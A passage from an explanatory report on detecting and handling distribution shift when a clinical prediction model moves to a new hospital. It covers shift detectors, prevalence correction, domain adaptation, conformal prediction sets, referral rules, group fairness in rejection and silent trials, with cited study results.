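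| Method | Allowed false-alarm rate | Heart disease: 10, 20, 50 patients | Lymph nodes: 10, 20, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box comparison of predictions | 5% | 13%, 22%, 46% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| Program trained to tell A's inputs from B's | 5% | 15%, 51%, 98% | 11%, 59%, 59% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 24%, 57%, 82% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 45%, 88%, 100% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
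| D3M | 10% | 38%, 25%, 69% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

Detectron's advantage is largest with very few patients. With 50 heart patients, a program that learned to tell the two groups apart did almost as well. In the heart comparison, Detectron and that program used decision trees while the other methods in the original study used a small neural network, so the results aren't fully comparable.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies only when B's patients have the same distribution as A's, so it does not cover a harmless shift, such as a younger population for whom the model works equally well. Ginsberg and colleagues tested harmful shifts and no shift, so their detection rates do not show that Detectron avoids false alarms on harmless ones.

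Disagreement also doesn't prove that the installed model is wrong. As in the earlier lab test, it means only that A's labels don't determine the answer. Ginsberg and colleagues did find that disagreement was linked to errors on everyday photographs, where removing the disputed images raised the model's accuracy on the rest.

### Monitoring without the source data

Detectron needs A's training records each time B runs it, which is a problem when a vendor holds those records. D3M avoids this by doing most of the work before the model leaves the vendor.

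The vendor trains the model's last layer to hold a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. For a batch of patients from A, the program draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from that range and records the highest rate of disagreement with the model's average prediction. The vendor repeats this for 1,000 batches and stores the results. B runs the same calculation on its own patients and raises an alarm if the result is above the 90th percentile of the stored values. B doesn't need A's records or any retraining, but the vendor must have built the model this way.

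Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M avoids raising alarms when a shift does no harm. They used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more patients over 85. Accuracy clearly fell, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives. This was an easy case, since 0.8% of the younger group died, compared with 7.8% of the older one.

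The D3M figures in the table are optimistic because the researchers counted only runs in which the false-alarm rate on A's patients stayed below 10%, and they chose settings partly by how well D3M detected the shifts in the test. B could check the false-alarm rate, but it would have no known shift to use for tuning the detection rate. The results also varied widely between runs. With 20 heart patients, the average detection rate was 25% and the standard deviation was 28 percentage points. With 200 patients, detection reached 99%, so B would do better to wait for a larger batch unless it needs an answer urgently.

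D3M can also fail when the original model is inaccurate. If the model and an alternative are each wrong for 10% of A's patients, they could disagree on up to 20% of those patients. A shift that makes them disagree on 15% of B's patients would then look normal. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the detection rate is on the order of the false-alarm rate, however many patients B has. Their guarantees also assume no concept shift, which unlabeled inputs cannot reveal.

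Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose B tests 100 batches with a detector that flags 88% of batches with a harmful shift and 5% of those without one. If two batches contain a harmful shift, B should expect about two real alarms and five false ones. If 20 do, it should expect about 18 real alarms and four false ones. An alarm at a new site, where large differences are common, therefore deserves more weight than one during routine monitoring of a site where the model has worked for years.

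### Correcting for a change in prevalence

After an alarm, B may adapt the model. The simplest adaptation assumes label shift, a change only in how common the disease is. B can then estimate its own disease rate from the share of patients the model flags.

A's labeled records supply the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate. If the disease rate at B is π, the share of patients the model flags there should be

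flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives

π = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the earlier pneumonia example, a certain shadow appeared on the X-rays of 50% of pneumonia patients and 1% of everyone else. If the shadow serves as the model's flag and 3.45% of B's X-rays have it, the estimated pneumonia rate is (0.0345 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 5%. B can then update each patient's predicted risk by multiplying the odds of pneumonia by the ratio of new to old background odds. For a patient with the shadow, this raises the predicted risk from about 5% to 72%. Lipton and colleagues' original black-box shift estimator extends the calculation to any number of labels by solving one equation for each.

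The correction can do serious harm if the assumption is wrong. Suppose pneumonia is still present in only 0.1% of patients, but B's scanner produces the shadow in 2% of healthy people instead of 1%. About 2.05% of X-rays then have the shadow, and the formula gives a pneumonia rate of 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate. B would raise everyone's predicted risk because of a scanner fault. The danger is greatest for rare diseases, where most flags are false positives even in normal times. B should look for independent evidence of a change in prevalence, such as public health reports of an outbreak, before making the correction.

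### Making the two hospitals look alike

Unsupervised domain adaptation is a more general approach that uses labeled source data and unlabeled target data to train a new model. Many versions work on a neural network's internal representation, the set of numbers the network computes from a patient's inputs before it makes a prediction. The developer trains the network to minimize

prediction error on A's labeled patients + λ × distance between A's and B's representations

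The weight λ determines how strongly the network must make the two groups look alike. One version of the distance compares averages and correlations, and another uses MMD. In adversarial learning, a second network is trained to predict which hospital each patient came from, while the first is trained to make those predictions fail. These methods are meant to make the first network drop hospital-specific details, such as scanner brightness, and keep the signs of disease.

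However, the network can also remove differences that matter. Suppose 10% of A's patients and 30% of B's have sepsis. If the two groups' representations match perfectly, the model must flag the same share of patients at both hospitals. If it flags the correct 10% at A, it flags only 10% at B and misses at least two-thirds of the sepsis cases there.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested several of these methods on intensive care records from one Boston hospital, using MIMIC-IV data from 2008 to 2019. The models predicted death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. The target period was 2017 to 2019, so the study concerns change over time rather than a move between hospitals.

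Guo and colleagues compared adapted models with ordinary models trained on the same labeled records from 2008 to 2016. The adapted models also used data from between 100 and 1,500 unlabeled patients from the target years. Some adapted models were slightly better than the ordinary ones and others slightly worse, and the number of unlabeled patients made no meaningful difference.

The researchers expressed the sepsis results as outcomes for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. An alert goes off when the predicted risk is above 10%.

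| Training data | Test years | Missed sepsis cases, out of 11 | False alarms, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| Labels from 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| Labels from 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| Labels from 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabeled patients from 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| Labels from 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adding six more years of labels made more difference than adding unlabeled patients. The model trained on labels from the target years had the fewest false alarms, but it missed one more case than the models trained on data from 2008–2016.

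When the researchers tuned the adaptation methods on labeled patients from 2014 to 2016, they mostly chose small values of λ, which left the models almost unchanged. Larger values did not help either. B would have to choose λ without labels of its own, and could easily choose a value that makes the model worse.

The evidence for adapting without labels is no more encouraging between hospitals. Reweighting did not help predict psychiatric readmissions in Boston. In the 2026 sepsis comparison by Tranchellini and colleagues, the local models that did best used all the target hospital's labels, so their advantage is evidence for obtaining labels.

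### Training on the model's own answers

In pseudo-labeling, the model's confident predictions for unlabeled patients become labels for another round of training. Using the model's exact probabilities as labels would change nothing, because its predictions would already match them. The developer has to modify them first, for example by turning a 3% chance of disease into a firm "no disease" and discarding uncertain cases.

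Daly, Lightbody and Temko (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of deep learning know-how and data*, used this method to detect seizures in newborns from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They trained a model on 112 labeled hours from a hospital in Helsinki and adapted it to a maternity hospital in Cork, Ireland, with 169 unlabeled hours from 53 babies. They discarded the 1.5% of the Cork recordings most likely to contain seizures, labeled the rest "no seizure", and retrained the model on the data from both hospitals.

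The test set contained 4,570 hours from 78 other recordings of babies in Cork. AUC90 in the table covers only the part of the curve where the model correctly identifies more than 90% of non-seizure moments. This part matters most in practice because staff will not tolerate frequent false alarms.

| Training data | AUC | AUC90 |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki labels | 96.3% | 72.3% |
| Helsinki labels and 169 pseudo-labeled hours from Cork | 96.8% | 78.3% |
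| 889 labeled hours from Cork | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Pseudo-labeling raised AUC by only 0.5 percentage points, but it raised AUC90 by 6 points, about 40% of the difference between the Helsinki model and the one trained on Cork's labels. Some of the remaining difference may be because the Cork training set was much larger.

Daly and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant, but their test used more than 16 million data points from overlapping stretches of EEG, and only 23 of the babies had seizures. The result could be quite different in another 23 babies with seizures, which the test does not account for.

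The method suited this task because seizures took up only 1.3% of the test recordings, so labeling almost everything "no seizure" is nearly always right. It would be riskier if seizures were more common. If they made up 5% of the 169 hours, discarding 1.5% of those hours would still leave about 6 hours of seizures labeled "no seizure".

Pseudo-labeling is also dangerous when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose the model estimates a 3% chance of error for B's 2,000 unfamiliar patients but gets 30% of them wrong. A confidence threshold would let most of those wrong answers into the new training data, and the retrained model would repeat them with even more confidence.

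### Rules on changing a cleared model

A hospital may not be free to adapt a model even if it has a good method. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products as devices. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new review. Getting one for a separate version at every hospital would be impractical.

Since December 2022, U.S. law has allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance covers changes that differ between sites as well as changes to every copy of the product.

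This could allow a vendor to retrain a model on each hospital's data or choose a local alert threshold. But the plan must set out how the vendor will test each new version and what result that version must achieve. A vendor could perhaps adapt the model with unlabeled data, but without any local labels it would be hard to show that the new version meets an accuracy target.

The plan also belongs to the manufacturer. If B retrained a cleared model on its own, it would be using a version the FDA had not reviewed. B can still monitor the inputs with a separate program, and it can decide not to use the model. Hospitals have more freedom with models that are not regulated devices, including many they build for their own use, but they have to do the testing themselves.

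Subasri and colleagues (2025), citing a 2021 paper, wrote that the rules did not clearly define which parts of a clinical AI system may change after authorization. The U.S. rules have become more specific since 2021. The EU AI Act takes an approach similar to the FDA's. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented it at the first assessment. A hospital that makes a substantial modification can take on the provider's legal duties. These parts of the Act do not yet apply to medical devices.

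### When to reject the site, adapt or buy labels

An alarm from a disagreement test is a good reason not to install the model until someone has labeled some of B's patients. If nobody can label any, B should usually reject it for the whole site, because the experiments give little reason to expect that adaptation without labels will repair the model.

Rejecting a model can also harm patients. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that if a detector clears a model for hospitals B and C but not for D, patients at D may receive worse care. This matters most where the alternative to the model is poor. Daly and colleagues note that EEG machines are widely available in developed countries but experts who can read newborn EEG are not. A unit with no such expert might reasonably accept a less accurate model than a unit with an expert on call would.

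Even if there is no alarm, B still needs labels, because concept shift could be causing the model to fail. How many it needs depends on how large a problem it wants to detect. Suppose the model's error rate was 5% at A and is 10% at B. Checking about 150 random patients would give B roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 15 minutes per chart, this would take less than 40 hours. B would need far more charts to measure how many cases of a rare disease the model misses.

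Adaptation without labels makes most sense when B has outside evidence about what changed, such as an outbreak, or when nearly all the unlabeled data must belong to one class, as in newborn seizure detection. Either way, B should keep the original model and compare it with the adapted one before switching.

That comparison can require few labels. When there are only two possible labels, the old and new models make the same mistakes wherever they agree, so B only needs to label patients on whom they disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 400 of 10,000 patients. B labels a random 50 of the 400 and finds that the new model is right for 35 and the old one for 15. B would then estimate that the new model makes about 160 fewer errors across all 10,000 patients, with a plausible range of about 50 to 250. If missed cases are worse than false alarms, B should count the two kinds of error separately,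 because a model with fewer errors overall could still miss more patients who are ill.

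## Tests on stored records: rejecting individual patients

A site-level test gives hospital B a single decision about the model. But in the running example, the model does badly for only 2,000 of B's 10,000 patients, so B needs a rule to identify them. Researchers test such rules as they test site-level alarms, by hiding the labels in old records until they check the results.

### Prediction sets

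Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, a preprint, tested a rule based on conformal prediction. This method replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, which should contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model, but it needs some labeled patients whom the model did not train on, called calibration patients. A simple version for a sepsis model works as follows:

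1. For each of 99 calibration patients, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true label. The resulting score is high when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score each label would have if it were true, and include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. For a patient with a 10% risk of sepsis, the set contains only "no sepsis", and for a patient with a 40% risk, it contains both labels.

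The guarantee assumes that a new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. With n calibration patients and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the calibration score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

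Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label. A set with both labels always contains it, so a method could reach 100% coverage by giving every patient both labels, which would provide no information. A set with both labels means that the model has declined to choose, and the clinician should assess the patient as they would without it. It does not mean that the patient has an even chance of sepsis.

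### Weighting A's patients to resemble B's

The counting argument fails if B's patients differ from the calibration patients, who come from A. Suppose 10% of A's patients and 50% of B's are over 75. At A, the sets miss the true label for 28% of the older patients and 8% of the younger ones, or 10% overall. With the same threshold, the sets at B miss the true label for 18% of patients, so coverage is 82% instead of 90%.

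Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration patient by the density ratio. Here, each older patient from A counts five times (50%/10%) and each younger one 0.56 times (50%/90%). The threshold then rises until the weighted miss rate is back to 10%, so more patients get both labels. The method needs no labels from B, but it assumes covariate shift.

With hundreds of inputs, nobody can calculate the ratio by counting patients of each kind. Tuwani and Beam instead trained a classifier to tell one hospital's patients from the other's. If it gives a patient a probability c of coming from B, then

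density ratio = c / (1 − c) × (number of patients from A / number from B)

With equal numbers from each hospital, a patient with a c of 0.8 has a ratio of 4.

### Results from U.S. intensive care units

Tuwani and Beam used the eICU database, which holds 200,859 admissions to 208 U.S. hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They selected 73,718 adults and calculated 306 inputs for each from 20 variables, such as heart rate, temperature and admission diagnosis. They trained models at single hospitals and tested them at others. At each source hospital, they used 70% of the patients for training and 30% for calibration, and they repeated this split 100 times.

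The hospitals differed so much that classifiers could tell their patients apart with a mean AUROC of 0.94. Models also did worse at a new hospital in 87% of comparisons for predicting death, 98% for identifying medical conditions and 58% for predicting the remaining length of stay. The table compares the two conformal methods at a target coverage of 90%.

| Task | Hospitals | Evaluations below 90% coverage, unweighted → weighted | Average set size, unweighted → weighted |
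|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from the first 48 hours of data | 16 | 63% → 5% | 1.31 → 1.64 of 2 labels |
| Eight medical conditions, from the whole stay | 7 | 78% → 27% | 4.85 → 6.81 of 8 |
| Remaining days in intensive care, from the first 24 hours | 15 | 60% → 10% | 7.9 → 34.0 days |

Weighting clearly improved coverage. But the counts include shortfalls of any size, and without weighting, the shortfalls for death and length of stay ranged from about 1 to 30 percentage points. A method with a true coverage of exactly 90% would fall slightly below 90% in about half of all tests by chance. The weighted method fell below 90% in only 5% of the tests on death, so its coverage was probably above 90% at most hospitals, which means its sets were often larger than necessary.

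Weighting means that fewer patients get an answer. The sets for predicting death had an average size of 1.64, so if none were empty, 64% of patients got both labels and only 36% got a single label. Without weighting, 69% got a single label.

The 90% guarantee also puts only a loose limit on errors among those answers. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so every miss is a patient with a single label. If coverage is exactly 90%, the misses are 10% of all patients but 28% of those who got an answer. The selective error would be lower wherever coverage was above 90%, but the guarantee does not rule out 28%. By comparison, 8.4% of the whole group died in the hospital, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 92% of the time but would have missed every death.

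For the other two tasks, many of the weighted sets were nearly useless. The sets for medical conditions often included all eight. The typical stay in intensive care was 2.3 days, so a range of 34 days would be too wide for planning beds.

Tuwani and Beam interpret the better coverage as evidence that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals. This is weak evidence, because larger sets raise coverage whatever caused the shortfall. A stronger test would compare the weighted sets with unweighted ones enlarged to the same average size. Tuwani and Beam acknowledge that their method may not handle label shift or concept shift, and that these shifts may explain the poor results for medical conditions.

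### When the hospitals barely overlap

An AUROC of 0.94 suggests that the hospitals had little in common. If the classifier's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for each hospital, the curves would share only about 27% of their area. The few patients at A who most resemble B's would then get most of the weight. A source hospital with 600 patients would have 180 for calibration, and these might provide no more information than a handful of B's own labeled patients.

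Weighted conformal prediction has a safeguard for this. Because the new patient's true score is unknown, the method treats it as infinitely high and adds the patient's weight to the calibration total. If that weight is more than 10% of the new total, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every label, so the model declines. For example, if the calibration weights add up to 300 and the new patient has a weight of 50, their share is 50/350, or 14%, which is above the limit.

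The safeguard works only if the estimated weight is about right. A patient with no counterpart at A has an infinite density ratio, but the classifier will usually give a finite one. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, a predicted probability of 0.99 that a patient came from B gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. B knows which hospital each patient came from, so it can check these probabilities without medical labels, but it would need thousands of similar patients to tell whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 of them came from A.

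The classifier may also rely on differences that do not affect risk. Nurses at A might record temperature every hour, and nurses at B every four hours. The weights would then favor A's patients whose charts happen to look like B's, and B would get larger sets for no medical reason. Staff can leave such inputs out of the comparison if they are confident that they do not help predict the outcome. But how often temperature is recorded sometimes does help, since nurses check sicker patients more often.

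If hardly any of B's patients resemble A's, nearly every set will contain both labels, which in practice means B has rejected the model for the whole site.

### Referring the least confident cases

A simpler rule is to refer the patients for whom the model is least confident. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, tested this rule on models that look for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. They trained the models on retinal photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India. The table shows results for a standard neural network, first when it answered for everyone and then averaged over all possible referral rates.

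| Test images | AUROC, no referral → average with referral | Accuracy, no referral → average with referral |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.87 → 0.91 | 89% → 95% |
| India | 0.94 → 0.86 | 86% → 90% |

Referral improved both measures on the U.S. images. On the Indian images, AUROC was 0.91 after the model referred the half it was least confident about, but only 0.82 after it referred 70%.

Srivastava and colleagues found that one of their more advanced models was very confident when it called some healthy eyes diseased, sometimes more confident than in any of its correct "healthy" answers. A confidence rule refers such patients last, so they make up a growing share of the healthy patients who remain. Referral still raised average accuracy by four points, but the drop in AUROC means that the model was worse at separating diseased from healthy eyes among the patients it kept.

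More sophisticated uncertainty estimates did not solve the problem. Srivastava and colleagues compared ten methods, and only two performed steadily better as the model referred more patients.

The first, split referral, ranks patients the model calls diseased separately from those it calls healthy, and refers the same share of each group. If the model calls 600 patients diseased and 400 healthy, a 50% referral rate means referring the 300 "diseased" patients and the 200 "healthy" patients about whom the model is least confident. This prevents confident false positives from taking the place of correct "healthy" answers among the cases the model keeps. Average AUROC rose from 0.87 for the basic version of the model to 0.96. B can do this with a purchased model and no labels, although it may have to refer many patients from a group in which the model is nearly always right.

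The second successful method, adversarial learning with unlabeled target images, raised average AUROC to 0.98. On chest X-rays, both methods raised it from 0.84 to 0.88. Similar adaptation methods had made no meaningful difference on the Boston intensive care records, so success may depend on the kind of data. Two cameras can produce visibly different pictures of the same disease, and a network can learn to ignore the difference.

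Reweighting the training images by the density ratio did not help. Average AUROC was 0.85 on retinal images and 0.82 on X-rays, slightly below the basic model's. A large neural network can fit nearly every training image regardless of its weight, so the weights may have little effect on what it learns. Weighted conformal prediction uses the weights only to set a threshold and leaves the model unchanged.

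Srivastava and colleagues needed labels from the new sites to find out which two of the ten methods worked. A hospital without labels could easily have chosen one of the other eight. They recommend testing these methods on data from the relevant population before use.

A model's confidence can also be unreliable for particular diseases. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that combine several types of intensive care data to identify medical conditions. Referring uncertain cases sometimes made performance substantially worse, even for models that scored well on standard measures. The models were often uncertain when they were right and confident when they were wrong, especially about conditions underrepresented in the data, and averages over all conditions could hide this.

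### Unfamiliar patients in Dutch intensive care

B can also use novelty rejection, which rejects inputs unlike the training data. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) examined this approach in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, using data from 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals. Their models predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. A separate program, an autoencoder, learned to compress patient records and reconstruct them. It reconstructs records more accurately when they resemble those it learned from, so a large reconstruction error marks an unfamiliar patient.

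Models from the two teaching hospitals, Maasstad and OLVG, had AUROCs of about 0.70 at Amsterdam University Medical Center, compared with 0.765 for Amsterdam's own model. All the models did worse on the most unfamiliar 1% of patients. Among the other 99%, the models from other hospitals performed about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar patients. Rejecting the most unfamiliar 1% would therefore remove some poor predictions, but rejecting the most unfamiliar 20% might improve the remaining predictions little more than rejecting patients at random.

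The most serious error affected heart surgery patients, who made up about half the patients at both OLVG and Amsterdam. For those at Amsterdam, the OLVG model predicted an average risk of 8.5%, but only 2.2% returned or died. The model still ranked them almost as well as Amsterdam's own model did, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.773. A doctor who kept patients in intensive care when their predicted risk was above 5% could have kept many of these patients there unnecessarily.

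OLVG had plenty of heart surgery patients, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would probably miss this error. Dam and colleagues suggest that the hospitals' surgical techniques and discharge procedures may explain the difference, which would make it a concept shift.

A few outcomes would be enough to reveal the problem, since the OLVG model would predict 17 returns or deaths among 200 of Amsterdam's heart surgery patients and only about four would occur. These outcomes are known within a week and need little or no chart review. Amsterdam could then adjust the predicted risks for this group. A single adjustment for all patients would not work, because the model's predictions for Amsterdam's other patients were much closer to the true rate.

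### When the disease is rarer or more common

A change in prevalence can make a rule for clearing patients dangerous even when its overall coverage looks normal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, using models that predict death within two years from lung cancer data. Their system released a patient without human review if the prediction set contained only "survives", flagged the patient as urgent if it contained only "dies", and sent the patient for ordinary review if it contained both labels or neither.

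They tested models built on one group of patients on another group of 123, of whom 28 died. In each of 200 random splits, they used 31 patients to adjust the predicted risks to the new death rate, another 31 to set the conformal threshold, and the remaining 61 to measure the results. The table is for a model based on clinical data, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Method | Patients sent for human review | Deaths among patients released, as a share of all deaths |
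|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no adjustment | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, adjusted for prevalence | 42.5% | 39% |
| Separate threshold for each true label | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The adjustment cut the workload by more than half, and coverage hardly changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Survivors are the majority, so good results for them can hide poor results for the others. If α is the allowed miss rate and π is the share of patients who die, the guarantee implies only that

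coverage among patients who die ≥ 1 − α/π

With a miss rate of 10% and a death rate of 22.8%, this lower limit is 56%. At the lowest sepsis rate in the Epic study, 2.2%, the limit is negative, so a system could miss every case of sepsis and still have 90% coverage.

Separate thresholds correct the guarantee by requiring 90% coverage among patients who die and 90% among those who survive. But each threshold needs enough patients with that label, and at 90% coverage, a finite threshold for death requires at least nine deaths. With fewer, every set includes "dies" and the system can't release anyone. Groups of 31 patients contained only 7.1 deaths on average, so nearly everyone needed review.

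More labels help only gradually. With 55 calibration patients, the system still sent 84.5% for review and released 6.7% of those who died. For a disease as rare as sepsis, B would need to label about 590 random charts to have a 90% chance of finding nine cases. At 15 minutes per chart, the labeling would take about 150 hours.

These figures come from only 28 deaths and varied widely from split to split. The 39% had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The effect also depends on the model. For a second model, based on features of the scans, the adjustment made almost no difference. With or without the adjustment, one threshold released about 41% of the patients who died. A conformal method designed for label shift did much worse on that model, releasing 84.5% of them. This can happen when a method assumes, as this one does and Li and colleagues did not, that label shift is the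 only difference between the groups.

Language models can have a similar problem. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) tested compressed models that accept or reject information extracted from patient summaries. When a compressed model's preference for one answer is too weak, it passes the decision to its full-size version. One threshold was meant to keep disagreement with the full-size model below 5%. For one of the 11 models, the average over all decisions hid a disagreement rate of 17.4% among "reject" decisions.

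Suppose a compressed model disagrees with the full-size one on 2% of the items it accepts and 12% of those it rejects. If it rejects 20% of items, the two models disagree on 4% of all items. If it rejects 60% at a new site, they disagree on 8%, even though the rates for accepted and rejected items have not changed. In the researchers' tests, disagreement could exceed the set limit when this mix changed if both decisions shared a single threshold, but it stayed within the limit with separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject". For some models, the safe choice was to send every "reject" decision to the full-size version. These rates do not measure clinical errors, because the full-size model can also be wrong.

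For a diagnostic model, separate thresholds for each answer may not be enough, because prevalence also changes how often each answer is right, as in the pneumonia example. Separate thresholds for each true label avoid this problem under pure label shift. Patients with pneumonia then look the same at both hospitals, so A's labeled cases are enough to set the thresholds without any labels from B. Up to 10% of pneumonia patients could still get a set that contains only "no pneumonia", and the number of these patients would rise with prevalence.

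### Which changes need new labels

What B can do without labels depends on what has changed.

| Change at B | What B can do without its own labels | What B's own labels would add |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with good overlap | Reweight A's calibration patients to restore coverage | A check that the same inputs carry the same risk |
| Covariate shift, with little overlap | Reject unfamiliar patients | A way to learn which of them the model can assess |
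| Label shift | Use A's cases to set a threshold for each true label | A check that patients with the disease look the same |
| Concept shift | Nothing reliable | Evidence of the problem and the data to correct it |

B often can't tell from unlabeled records which change has occurred, so labeling a small random sample of records is useful even when reweighting would work in theory.

If B has labeled patients of its own, it can calibrate the prediction sets on them. The counting argument then holds at B regardless of the kind of shift, as long as B picks the calibration patients at random and new patients continue to resemble them. The argument fails if B labels only its strangest cases.

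This guarantee is still only an average. If B's sets were right for all of its 8,000 familiar patients and half of its 2,000 unfamiliar ones, overall coverage would be exactly 90%.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use some of the new labels to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old model's answer is correct. If the old model calls an image a tumor and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the new probability of a tumor is 70%. They use the remaining labels to calibrate the prediction sets. The method does not need A's training data. Because the audit model learns from the old model's actual mistakes, it can detect some concept shifts that a check on the inputs would miss.

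The method was tested on images of tissue samples. The old model came from one hospital, and the new data were 90% from that hospital and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labeled images, every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell short on images for which the old model was unreliable. The audit model raised coverage on those images without making the prediction sets much larger. Retraining the old model on the same labels produced unnecessarily large sets.

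This test resembles the situation of a laboratory that starts receiving some slides from a second hospital, and it is less informative about a model moved entirely to a new site. With 200 labels, only about 20 images would come from the second hospital, and the method has to divide these between training and calibration. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model can be hard to obtain with very few labels.

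### Unequal rejection

A rule that works well on average may still serve some groups of patients badly. Tuwani and Beam compared coverage across six ethnic categories, one of which was "unknown". For predicting death, unweighted sets reached the 90% coverage target in one category, while weighted sets reached it in five. For medical conditions, unweighted sets reached it in none and weighted sets in four. For length of stay, weighting improved coverage but left it below the target.

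The weights correct for differences between hospitals and are not designed to equalize coverage across groups. Some of the estimates must also be rough, since the 73,718 patients included only 413 Native Americans. A set with both labels counts as correct, so a group could reach 90% coverage mainly because the model declined to answer for most of its members. B should therefore compare the groups' acceptance rates as well as their coverage.

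Rejecting the least confident cases can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. This could happen if, for example, B has 900 patients in a large group and 100 in a small one, and the model tends to be confident when it is wrong about the small group.

| Group | Errors if the model answers for everyone | Patients rejected | Errors among patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 of 900 (10%) | 200 | 20 of 700 (3%) |
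| Small | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 | 24 of 70 (34%) |

The overall error rate falls from 12% to 6%, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to about 31. Patients in the small group who get an answer are more likely than before to get a wrong one. B could reject everyone in the small group, but they would then get none of the model's benefits and might wait longer for care.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate their warning about uneven rejection with software that classifies gender from photographs of faces. Commercial versions were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because developers had trained them mostly on lighter faces. Goldwasser and colleagues say their method should not be used in such cases because it could reject mostly dark-skinned people.

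Checking each group separately takes many labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Available Guardrails* how many a developer needs to certify that a model's answers are at least 90% correct. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 labeled patients for whom the model gave an answer to have an 80% chance of passing the check. Certifying five groups at once takes 287 in each, because every extra group adds another chance of a false certificate. Certifying 50 groups takes 450 in each, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9%.

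B can save effort by sampling from each group separately instead of from all patients. For five groups, it would need 1,435 labeled patients, or about 360 hours of chart review at 15 minutes each. But small groups may not have enough patients. Asian patients made up 1.6% of patients in the eICU study. At that rate, B would have about 160 among its 10,000 patients, too few to certify the model for them even if the model answered for every one. B could combine them with another group, but then it could not tell whether the model was less accurate for either group.

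## Silent trials on live patients

A silent trial tests the model on hospital B's live data, whereas the tests on stored records used data that hospitals had already collected and cleaned.

### How a silent trial works

1. B connects the model to its live records and decides when the model will make each prediction, such as at admission or every morning.
2. The program stores each patient's inputs, the model's output and the time. The staff treating the patient cannot see the output.
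3. Clinicians care for patients as usual.
4. Once the outcomes are known, a separate team adds the labels and compares them with the stored outputs.

The first two steps give B unlabeled target data from the first day, limited to what was available when the model made each prediction. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe a program at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They note that a vital sign often has two timestamps, one for when it was measured and one for when it was entered into the record. A test on stored records that used the measurement time would give the model readings that staff had not yet entered.

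The trial must last long enough to collect the labels. According to Yan and colleagues, this depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. Suppose B admits 10,000 patients a year and wants 100 cases of sepsis. This would take about five and a half months at the lowest sepsis rate in the Epic study (2.2%) and about seven weeks at the highest (7.1%). For a model that predicts death within six months, B would have to wait another six months after the last prediction.

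B can also run a rejection rule silently. The model still answers for every patient, including those the rule would reject, so B can label a sample from each group and count the model's errors. In the running example, the model should be wrong on about 5 of 100 accepted patients and about 30 of 100 rejected ones. B could not get this 30% error rate from unlabeled records. The clinicians' decisions about the rejected patients, made without the model, also give B an estimate of the reviewer's error rate in Chow's rule.

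### Kidney scans in Toronto

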